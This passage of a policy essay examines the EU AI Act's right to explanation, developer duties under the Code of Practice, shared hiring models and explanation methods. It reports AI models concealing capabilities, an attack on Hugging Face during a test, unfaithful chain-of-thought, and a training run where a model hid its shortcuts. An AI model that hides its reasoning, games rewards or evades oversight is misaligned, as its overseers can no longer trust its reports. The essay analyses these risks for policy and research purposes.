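*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), observes that older dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, and gives four reasons why this may not work for frontier AI. Some harms could be irreversible or global. Capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. A model might hide what it can do or get around the restrictions on it. Competition also pushes companies to put speed before safety.

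Stelling and colleagues write about how companies manage risk, not about the right to an explanation in Article 86. But that right is also a way of learning from things that have gone wrong, so their reasons are relevant to it too. Four objections follow.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only when there is a decision about a particular person. If someone used a frontier model to make a biological weapon, the victims would have no such decision to ask about. Neither would voters whom a model had manipulated, and they might not even know it had happened. This objection is sound, but it only limits what individual rights can cover. The rejected warehouse planner does have a decision to challenge, so the objection is no reason to deny her an explanation.

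The right also applies only after the harm is done. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told The Next Web that companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred". He is plainly right when the harm is mass death.

For harms that can be reversed, the objection fails. An employer can look at an application again, and a bank that wrongly refused a loan can grant it a month later. A hiring tool also makes thousands of similar decisions, so a complaint about one of them can improve the rest. This is much closer to the way aviation learned than to a single catastrophe. (Not every individual harm is reversible, of course, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.)

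A further objection is that the right assumes someone can understand the system. If a model can hide its abilities from professional testers, a recruiter is unlikely to work out why it marked a CV down. The strength of this objection depends on what the law means by an explanation. It would be very strong if the company had to give a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning. But the software firm could give the what-if answer that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* just by running the tool again on an edited CV, without understanding its parameters. And if Article 86 is mainly about the employer's own reasons, the employer needs to understand even less about the model.

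The objection also applies to developers' duties. Those duties depend on testers being able to discover what a model can do, and concealment would prevent that.

Finally, the right is against the deployer, which cannot see inside the model and has to rely on what its suppliers say about it. But the logistics company knows better than anyone how it used the score, including that the recruiter stopped reading at 71, which the developer does not know. That may be the more useful part of the explanation for the person who wants to know why she was turned down.

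### Why the developer is the obvious target

The positive case for duties on developers has fewer gaps. The developer chose the training data, has the test results, and can retrain the model, restrict it or take it off the market. If it fixes a fault in the model, it improves every product built on that model, whereas an employer that finds the same fault can only stop using its own tool.

This control ends once the developer publishes the model's parameters, because it cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are no longer far behind closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which developers using a blind coding leaderboard preferred to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Next Web. The safety of such a model depends almost entirely on what its developer does before publication.

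Regulators also have few developers to watch. The drafters had five to 15 companies in mind, while the employers, banks and schools that use AI must number at least in the hundreds of thousands. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Touzet argues that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the companies with the most capable models. She suggests starting with cyber risks, but warns against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing has visibly gone wrong there yet. The advantage of having few developers to watch will shrink if the Commission keeps the current compute threshold, because more and more models will pass it.

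The last and most important advantage is timing, since a developer can find and remove a danger before the public has access. But release may already be too late, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A signatory to the Code must carry out lighter evaluations at set points while developing a model it intends to sell, for example when training reaches a certain amount of compute. Papadatos notes that the Code does not cover a model used only for the company's own AI research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. He calls this a "crucial gap" for loss of control. The gap matters in practice because companies have good reason to keep their strongest models in-house for a while.

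### What safety researchers liked about the Code

The chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". People can be expected to praise their own work, but others who did not write the chapter were also enthusiastic.

Papadatos, who had sent the drafters comments during the consultation, thought the rules on analyzing risk were a major advance. Companies had typically tested only whether a model reached some level of capability, and had not estimated the risk of harm, which the Code requires. He also welcomed the fixed list of four risks. In July 2025 no company's safety policy covered all of them properly. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

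CSET likewise judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* seems to point the other way. It compared the third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and, for most of the safety measures, found relevant passages from at least five of them. The two findings are compatible, because most of the measures had a precedent somewhere but no company was doing all of them.

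The Code gives no presumption of conformity, so Papadatos and CSET were both wrong to expect that one would encourage companies to sign. They disagreed about openness. Papadatos counted the published summaries of frameworks and model reports among the gains, while CSET, whose reading is closer to the text, regretted that companies only have to publish them under limited conditions.

### Companies set their own limits

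The most common complaint is that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He concedes that regulators cannot yet set numbers like this for every AI risk, but thinks future rules should work toward them.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers must decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody makes them disclose these decisions as choices rather than findings. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to choose. She overstates the problem a little, because signatories already have to justify their risk criteria to the AI Office. But two companies can justify their criteria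 in such different terms that officials cannot compare them, and a common classification would help.

The safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves had a median score of 18% when Stelling and colleagues assessed those published by 12 companies by late 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that covered how a company identifies, analyzes, reduces and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%.

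All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could allow the whole industry to become less careful.

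Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for a young industry. Their more telling finding is that a company adopting the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall comes from things at least one company has already promised to do. However, the scores measure what companies have written and are weak evidence of what they do. A company could ignore a good framework, or take more care than it promises.

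A more recent assessment covers practice as well as paper. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight each indicator deserved, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the results for six companies whose position on the Code is known:

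| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C |
| Meta | No | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, did better than two companies that signed. Mistral's F does not show that it breached the Code. The institute marked Mistral down largely for having no published framework, but the Code mainly requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, and Mistral may have done so without publishing one. CSET's complaint about secrecy applies here, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has a good private framework or none at all.

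The reviewers found that even the better frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who, apart from senior executives, could stop a release. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some of these companies would now pause only if their competitors did.

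The Code partly limits this kind of retreat by signatories, because their own criteria bind them whatever competitors do. They can rewrite the criteria, but must record what they changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions lacked such a record. Whether this works depends on how the AI Office responds when a signatory gives a bad reason for a change.

The two sets of grades are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, and both organizations campaign for stricter rules. But their conclusions are close to those of a more cautious source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, which found that the effectiveness of company frameworks is uncertain. The frameworks rarely set explicit numerical limits of the kind used in aviation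 and nuclear power, and no standardized outside audits show whether companies keep to them. The previous year's update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cited research on older voluntary promises, which found that companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

### Who checks what companies say

No official has to approve a frontier model before its release. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI-safety center, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as how much compute a company used or how a model did in its tests. They also want the Commission to use all its powers if a developer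 falls short, up to fines and removal of the model from the market.

A licensing system would go further, since officials could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. It would also need many more officials, or safe models would wait behind dangerous ones. For now, the AI Office has trouble even getting access to models. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to examine some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August 2026, developers have had to give access when the Commission formally requires it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* suggests that the pool of outside evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

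That staff is small. In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A year later it had 38, out of 145 in the whole office, according to a Commission official interviewed by Soares. Other counts from 2026 range from 36 to 40. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people. Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

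The chairs and vice-chairs were as worried about the quality of the AI Office's staff as about their number. Britain's AI Security Institute has no law to enforce, yet it hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying far more than government usually does and deciding quickly. The chairs and vice-chairs feared that such experts would turn down jobs in Brussels if the Commission kept its normal hiring rules. They also found that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI, because everyone was busy with the next deadline. The Commission has acted on at least one of their requests by launching a confidential channel for whistleblowers as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

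Papadatos doubts that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. He has a point, though the threat of losing the European market should worry them more. That threat works only if companies believe it, and the Trump administration has made clear that it resents European penalties on American companies. This is one reason researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission in July 2026, urging it to use its new powers fully. Bengio and Russell signed the letter, according to CERNAI, a research center at the University of Pavia. SaferAI helped organize it, and Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

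Four months in, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had announced no fines. These were the right questions, but the Commission asked them after the attacks. Brando Benifei, the member of Parliament who had protested against the Code's third draft, said of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office may have known more than he did, since companies report incidents to it in confidence. If it did not, regulating developers has yet to deliver its main advantage, which is that someone can act before the harm occurs.

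## The case that each set of rules needs the other

Several legal scholars argue for both individual rights and institutional duties. They think that an individual applicant seldom succeeds without a regulator's help, and that a regulator who never hears from applicants will overlook faults that matter to them. Most of these scholars wrote about the GDPR or early drafts of the AI Act, but their arguments also apply to the final Act, which contains both rights and duties.

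### What one person cannot do

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". They compared it with online consent, which in theory gives people control over their data but in practice means ticking a box under a policy they have not read. Someone who receives an explanation has to interpret it and work out whether it reveals a breach, which most people lack the time, money or expertise to do. Those who manage it may still be unable to change anything.

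The right also belongs to individuals, while systems typically do harm through how they classify groups. Edwards and Veale therefore wanted regulators and non-profit groups to review the accuracy and bias of whole systems as well as contest single decisions. The Court of Justice has since removed some of the legal obstacles they described, such as broad claims of trade secrecy, but its rulings don't give rejected applicants any more time or money to use the right.

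*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) explains why people harmed by an AI system may never bring a case. They often do not know that the system harmed them. If they do know, the harm may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also have accepted the practice for their own benefit, as when someone lets a company use their data and the company then uses it to help manipulate other people.

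Smuha is mainly concerned with harm to society, which she distinguishes from the sum of harms to individuals. People who never apply for a job still have an interest in living in a society that treats applicants equally, but they have no claim of their own when an employer's tool discriminates. She looks to environmental law for a remedy. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, people can obtain environmental information from public authorities, comment on projects and challenge decisions in court without showing that pollution harmed them. The AI Act offers few such rights beyond the weak right to complain under Article 85.

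### What regulators cannot do alone

According to AlgoSoc, when the Commission left individual rights out of its 2021 proposal, it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most errors and bias. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) had already argued that preventing errors is only one reason to regulate automated decisions. Even if a machine's prediction is correct, a rejected applicant may feel that it has treated her as an object, or doubt that its reasons were legitimate. Kaminski thinks only individual rights can fully address those concerns.

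Kaminski also argues that regulators cannot govern algorithms in partnership with companies unless both answer to the public and to the people affected. The Code of Practice is such a partnership, and the public sees little of it. A right to an explanation at least lets affected people compare what a company says about its system with what happened to them. Kaminski accepts that the two approaches will sometimes conflict. For example, an employer could use a clean audit to dismiss a complaint about something the auditors never examined.

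*Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* proposes the impact assessment as a link between the two approaches, because it requires a company to consider people's rights while designing the system. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the Article 27 assessment, which most private employers do not have to carry out.

Explanations and lawsuits come after a decision, and regulators often act only once a product is in use. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposes reversing this order by presuming that high-risk models are unlawful until their developers justify them. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Pasquale add that a public authority should license a system only after the company has shown that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They would begin with the largest companies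 and might apply some requirements to systems that affect more than a million people. Licenses would complement lawsuits and audits.

One of their arguments is that acting late can harm users. When the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, users who had come to depend on it suffered emotional distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that an earlier check could have spared those users.

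The AI Act will require the provider of a hiring tool to assess whether the tool complies before selling it, but the provider carries out this assessment itself. Requiring a license from a public authority would be stricter, though the authority could still miss a harm that appears only when many employers use the same model.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers screen applicants with the same model, which wrongly rejects 2% of qualified people. If a million qualified people apply to all ten, every employer rejects the same 20,000, because the model makes the same mistakes each time.

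Now suppose each employer uses a different tool with the same error rate, and the tools' mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17.

| | One shared model | Ten independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | 20,000 | About 183,000 |
| People with ten wrongful rejections | 20,000 | Practically none |

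The independent tools misjudge about nine times as many people, but most of those people lose only one of their ten chances. An employer that checked its own tool would find a 2% error rate either way.

Each of the 20,000 applicants could ask for ten explanations under Article 86. Every employer might honestly reply that the applicant's score was too low, mainly because of an unusual career history. The replies would look to her like ten separate judgments that she was not good enough. No employer would have to tell her that nine others used the same model, and most would probably not know. If she compared the letters, she might notice the repeated reason, but a weak candidate would also receive ten similar letters. To find the mistake, someone would need to know which employers shared the model and compare the results for many applicants.

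### Evidence on shared hiring tools

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that shared components in AI systems cause the same people to fail repeatedly. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested this on real applicants, using data from pymetrics, which assesses people through online games. The data covered about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection every time, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

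The pattern was different in an older study, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that the number of applicants who failed everywhere they applied closely matched what would be expected if the employers had made their decisions independently.

In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one company, but some people also failed everywhere when different models assessed them. One reason may be that pymetrics reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect many applications.

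Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the rejections were mistakes. But the 4% were probably suited to at least one job, because in the simulation every applicant would have received at least one recommendation if they had applied to every position.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discriminatory effects. But when the researchers examined positions separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. The researchers could do this analysis only because pymetrics agreed to share its data.

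Buying from different suppliers might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten companies to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

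That 17.3% is not an error rate, since one applicant in each pair had to lose. Bone and colleagues think the models' agreement rose largely because they had become better at judging skills and qualifications. But the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because post-training made the models less favorable to older applicants. Better judgment of skills does not explain this difference, because the researchers changed only the name and graduation date on otherwise identical profiles.

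Others doubt that shared models do much harm overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model leaves the same number of people jobless, though probably different people. Once the first employer has hired its favorites, the next must choose further down the same ranking, so it may hire someone the first rejected. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

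These are good replies to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but the point about rankings is weaker if employers use a fixed pass mark and never consider anyone below it. Total numbers also don't settle whether it is fair for the same people to be rejected every time. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that exclusion on this scale is unfair even when overall accuracy is high. Someone wrongly rejected once can try another employer, but the 20,000 have nowhere else to apply.

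### Would this count as a systemic risk?

The harm in the example clearly spreads through products built on the model, as Article 3(65) requires. Its effect might also be significant enough to meet the definition, which covers fundamental rights, particularly if the 20,000 were disproportionately older or disabled. If they shared only an unusual CV layout, the developer could more easily argue that no fundamental right was at stake.

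The harder condition to meet is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A shared mistake can do this kind of damage because many employers use the same product, whether or not that product is highly capable. Pymetrics used fairly simple models to score games, and all the models that Bone and colleagues tested could run on a single chip.

One could reasonably argue that more capable models make the problem worse, since post-training improved the models' choices and also made them agree more. But the evidence comes from small models, and some of the agreement was about who was better qualified. Under the current wording, a developer could defensibly decide that the harm is not systemic.

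The developer's tests might also miss it. Bone and colleagues conclude that evaluating models one at a time is not enough to understand the risks to a whole labor market, but that is mostly how the Code's evaluations work. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, describes a similar gap, in which the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules. In the example, the 20,000 would still be shut out even if all ten employers followed the rules and answered every request for an explanation.

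### What developers must tell other firms

The Act connects the two sets of rules in several places. Under Articles 53 and 25(4), the model's developer must already give the software firm information about the model. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

The European Union also amended Article 25(2) in 2026. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider's help now expressly includes information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This could help the new provider find the 2% of applicants the system misjudges, unless the original provider has ruled out high-risk uses.

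The Act does not clearly require the software firm to tell the developer in return whom its tool rejects. The developer may know which firms use its model but has no specific duty to compare their results. If the software firm suspects that the developer has broken the rules, it can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The Act gives rejected applicants no equivalent right to complain about a model.

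### When one authority supervises both

The AI Office is best placed to connect a complaint about a product with a fault in the model when it supervises both, as it usually does if the same company developed them. Under the amended Article 75, it also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, which could include a candidate-matching tool on LinkedIn.

There are exceptions for developers' own products. National or sectoral authorities remain responsible for systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

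The AI Office may use its powers over the systems it supervises in response to an individual complaint, even before it formally opens an investigation. It can inspect a company's premises, bring in outside experts, and order the company to explain a system and give access to it. It may use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include supervising the model underlying the system. A complaint about one applicant's score could therefore lead officials to a fault that affects every product built on that model.

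The AI Office does not have to take up the complaint. But if a national authority makes a reasoned request about one of these systems, the AI Office must state within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. Applicants may therefore do better to persuade their national authority to make the request.

If the AI Office finds a breach, it can fine the company and, to make it comply, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. It can also close a case by making the company's promises binding. The company has a right to defend itself and to see the file, but the new articles give the complainant neither right. The AI Office must publish the main content of its decision, so she can at least read that.

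When an independent firm built the hiring tool, a national authority is in charge. If it cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can use an older provision, Article 75(3), to ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant. This would work well for an authority that already suspected the model, but ten authorities that each saw one employer with a 2% error rate might have no reason to ask.

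### Equality bodies and data protection authorities

Article 77 gives equality bodies and data protection authorities access to documents that companies keep under the Act, if they need the documents for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

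If the documents don't settle whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organize technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority could run thousands of CVs through the hiring tool twice, changing only the applicant's age, and would learn far more than any one applicant could. But the equality body must first suspect the tool, perhaps because of a series of complaints. The Act also does not require anyone to record how the same applicants fared with different employers.

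Companies also need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to check for many kinds of discrimination. Only 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had stated their race. The new Article 4a allows model developers, employers and providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. It does not require model developers or employers to use the data, so those who would rather not find bias can choose not to.

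### Collective actions and product liability

Consumer groups have been able to enforce the AI Act through the Representative Actions Directive since 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus brought Article 110 into effect. An organization can obtain an order stopping a practice without proving that individual consumers suffered a loss. This is close to what Smuha wanted to borrow from environmental law.

If ten banks used the same credit model, a consumer group could challenge the practice without finding every borrower the model had excluded. But the high-risk rules will give the group little to enforce before December 2027. Jobseekers would gain less because they are usually not acting as consumers.

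The new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the developer of the model inside a tool. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

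These rules would help someone injured by a faulty AI medical device. They would do little for the 20,000 applicants, because the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost wages or discrimination on their own. A separate directive on AI liability might have made claims for such losses easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicants would have to rely mainly on national law and existing rules against discrimination. For that, they would need a comparison between employers, which none of their ten explanations contains.

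## Can a person understand the reasons of a more capable system?

Suppose the hiring tool predicts who will do well as a warehouse planner better than any recruiter can. The applicant who scored 52 asks the logistics company why it rejected her. The company has to answer, even though nobody there could have produced the ranking. Whether it can answer depends on what kind of explanation it owes her.

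The company could try to describe what happened inside the model as it read her CV. It could state what would have changed the result, such as that she would have scored 74 without the career break. Or it could justify the rejection by giving reasons why someone with her record would do the job less well. Even an excellent justification may have nothing to do with how the tool produced her score, and the statement about the career break can be true even if nobody knows how the tool produced either score.

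### What the law seems to require

Article 86 does not clearly cover a model's internal calculations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that an explanation under the GDPR could state what would have changed the result, and it did not ask for the internal calculations. BEUC argues that the same standard applies to Article 86, partly because both laws use the word "meaningful".

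The explanation must also match what the company actually did, however complex the system is. In this case, Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the actual assessment had found that she was not. An expert appointed by that court wanted her to receive a year's worth of other scores from the same calculation so she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal, but it required the company to explain the discrepancy.

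The company using the hiring tool therefore probably has to tell the applicant what would have changed her score and why it relied on the score. It does not have to describe how the model works internally, but any description it does give must be true, which is harder to ensure than it might seem.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that it runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the answer at somewhere near 92, while the other finds only the last digit, using a memorized rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding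 the tens.

That method correctly adds 36 and 59, so anyone checking only the description would have found nothing wrong with it, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process that need not resemble any human method. A hiring tool built on such a model could have the same problem, because a model trained on thousands of polite rejection letters can write another one regardless of what led to the applicant's score.

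To study how the model worked internally, the researchers built a more readable substitute for part of it, made up of 30 million "features". Many of these respond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas or a medical symptom. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another, then tested their findings by altering the original model. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento.

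They also applied the method to a task closer to professional judgment. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and suggested asking her about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active inside the model, although the text never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis. A doctor could recognize and assess the original reasoning.

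This is promising, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute is also an imperfect copy, so each finding is a hypothesis that needs testing on the original.

This work also requires access to the model's parameters, which an employer doesn't have. The software firm may not have it either, if it uses the model over the internet. The developer might investigate a few important cases this way, but nobody could yet promise each of the 360 applicants whose CVs went unread a reliable account of what happened inside the model.

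### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so it would be convenient if the company could send it to the applicant.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how complete such records are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

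Other tests gave quite different figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of their cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning therefore reveals some of what influences a model's answer, but how much depends heavily on the influence.

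Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without artificial hints planted in them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such cases. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others in these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

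A career break in a CV is like one of these hints. If the tool's written reasoning mentions the break, the company has good grounds to investigate, but the break may have lowered the applicant's score by twenty points even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

All the models in these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and later models may describe their reasoning more fully. But developers can also accidentally make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.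 In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

A software firm trying to prevent discrimination could easily repeat this mistake by penalizing the hiring tool whenever its reasoning mentions a career break. The tool might learn to ignore career breaks, but it might also learn to lower scores for them without saying so. In that case, the applicant would receive the same score with a more reassuring explanation.

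### Stating what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way around the inside of the model in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They suggested telling people the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different decision. If *x* is the person's actual data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the result she wanted, the company looks for alternative data *x′* that solve this problem:

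minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The function *d* measures how far apart the two sets of data are. One common version divides the change in each factor by the amount that factor typically varies between people and adds up the results. Without the division, a €1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as one extra year in a job.

Take a lender that approves anyone with at least 30 points and calculates the score like this:

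score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. A borrower who earns €32,000, owes €8,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 32 − 16 + 6 = 22, so the lender turns her down. If the other two factors stay the same, any one of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises from €32,000 to €40,000 | 30 | €10,000 | 0.8 |
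| Debt falls from €8,000 to €4,000 | 30 | €8,000 | 0.5 |
| Time in job rises from two years to five | 31 | 4 years | 0.75 |

Paying off €4,000 of debt is the smallest change by this measure, so the lender would tell her about that. She learns something she can use without seeing the formula. However, which change is smallest depends on how the lender measures distance, and she might find it easier to stay in her job for three more years than to find €4,000. The lender could also choose the true statement that embarrasses it least. If living in a different district would also have been enough, the lender might mention only her debt.

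A system that outperforms every loan officer is no harder to rerun on different data than the formula above. Rerunning it can show that a factor affected the decision but not whether it should have, and a borrower who wants to contest the decision needs to know both.

### When the data are a CV

The lender's formula has three numerical inputs, but a language model that reads a CV has no such list. The company could change any word, and there is no obvious way to decide whether deleting a sentence is a smaller change than adding a qualification. Researchers have still adapted the technique to text. For example, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies it to the prompts that people give to generative AI.

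Even a simple edit can be ambiguous. To remove the applicant's two-year gap, the company has to put something in its place. If it extends her previous job, she gains two years of experience, and her score might rise for that reason alone. If it moves her earlier jobs forward to close the gap, her total experience stays the same but her career starts later. If it adds a training course, she gains a qualification. The company should therefore specify which version it tested when it says she would have scored 74 "without the career break". It would be better to test all of them, plus one in which she spent the two years recovering from an illness, to see whether the tool penalizes the gap itself or the reason for it.

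Language models are also partly random. The same CV might score 52 on one run and 57 on the next, so a single comparison proves little. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues for treating this randomness as part of the model when working out what would have happened with a different input. The company could run each version of the CV 50 times. If the original reached the cut-off of 71 in 2 runs and the version without the gap reached it in 41, the applicant would have strong evidence that the gap counted against her.

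The software firm also needs to be able to run the model that produced the original score. Developers often replace their models, and if the old version is no longer available when the applicant asks for an explanation, logs that record only the score will not help. An employer that wants to answer such requests should cover this in its contract with the firm.

### Asking the model instead of testing it

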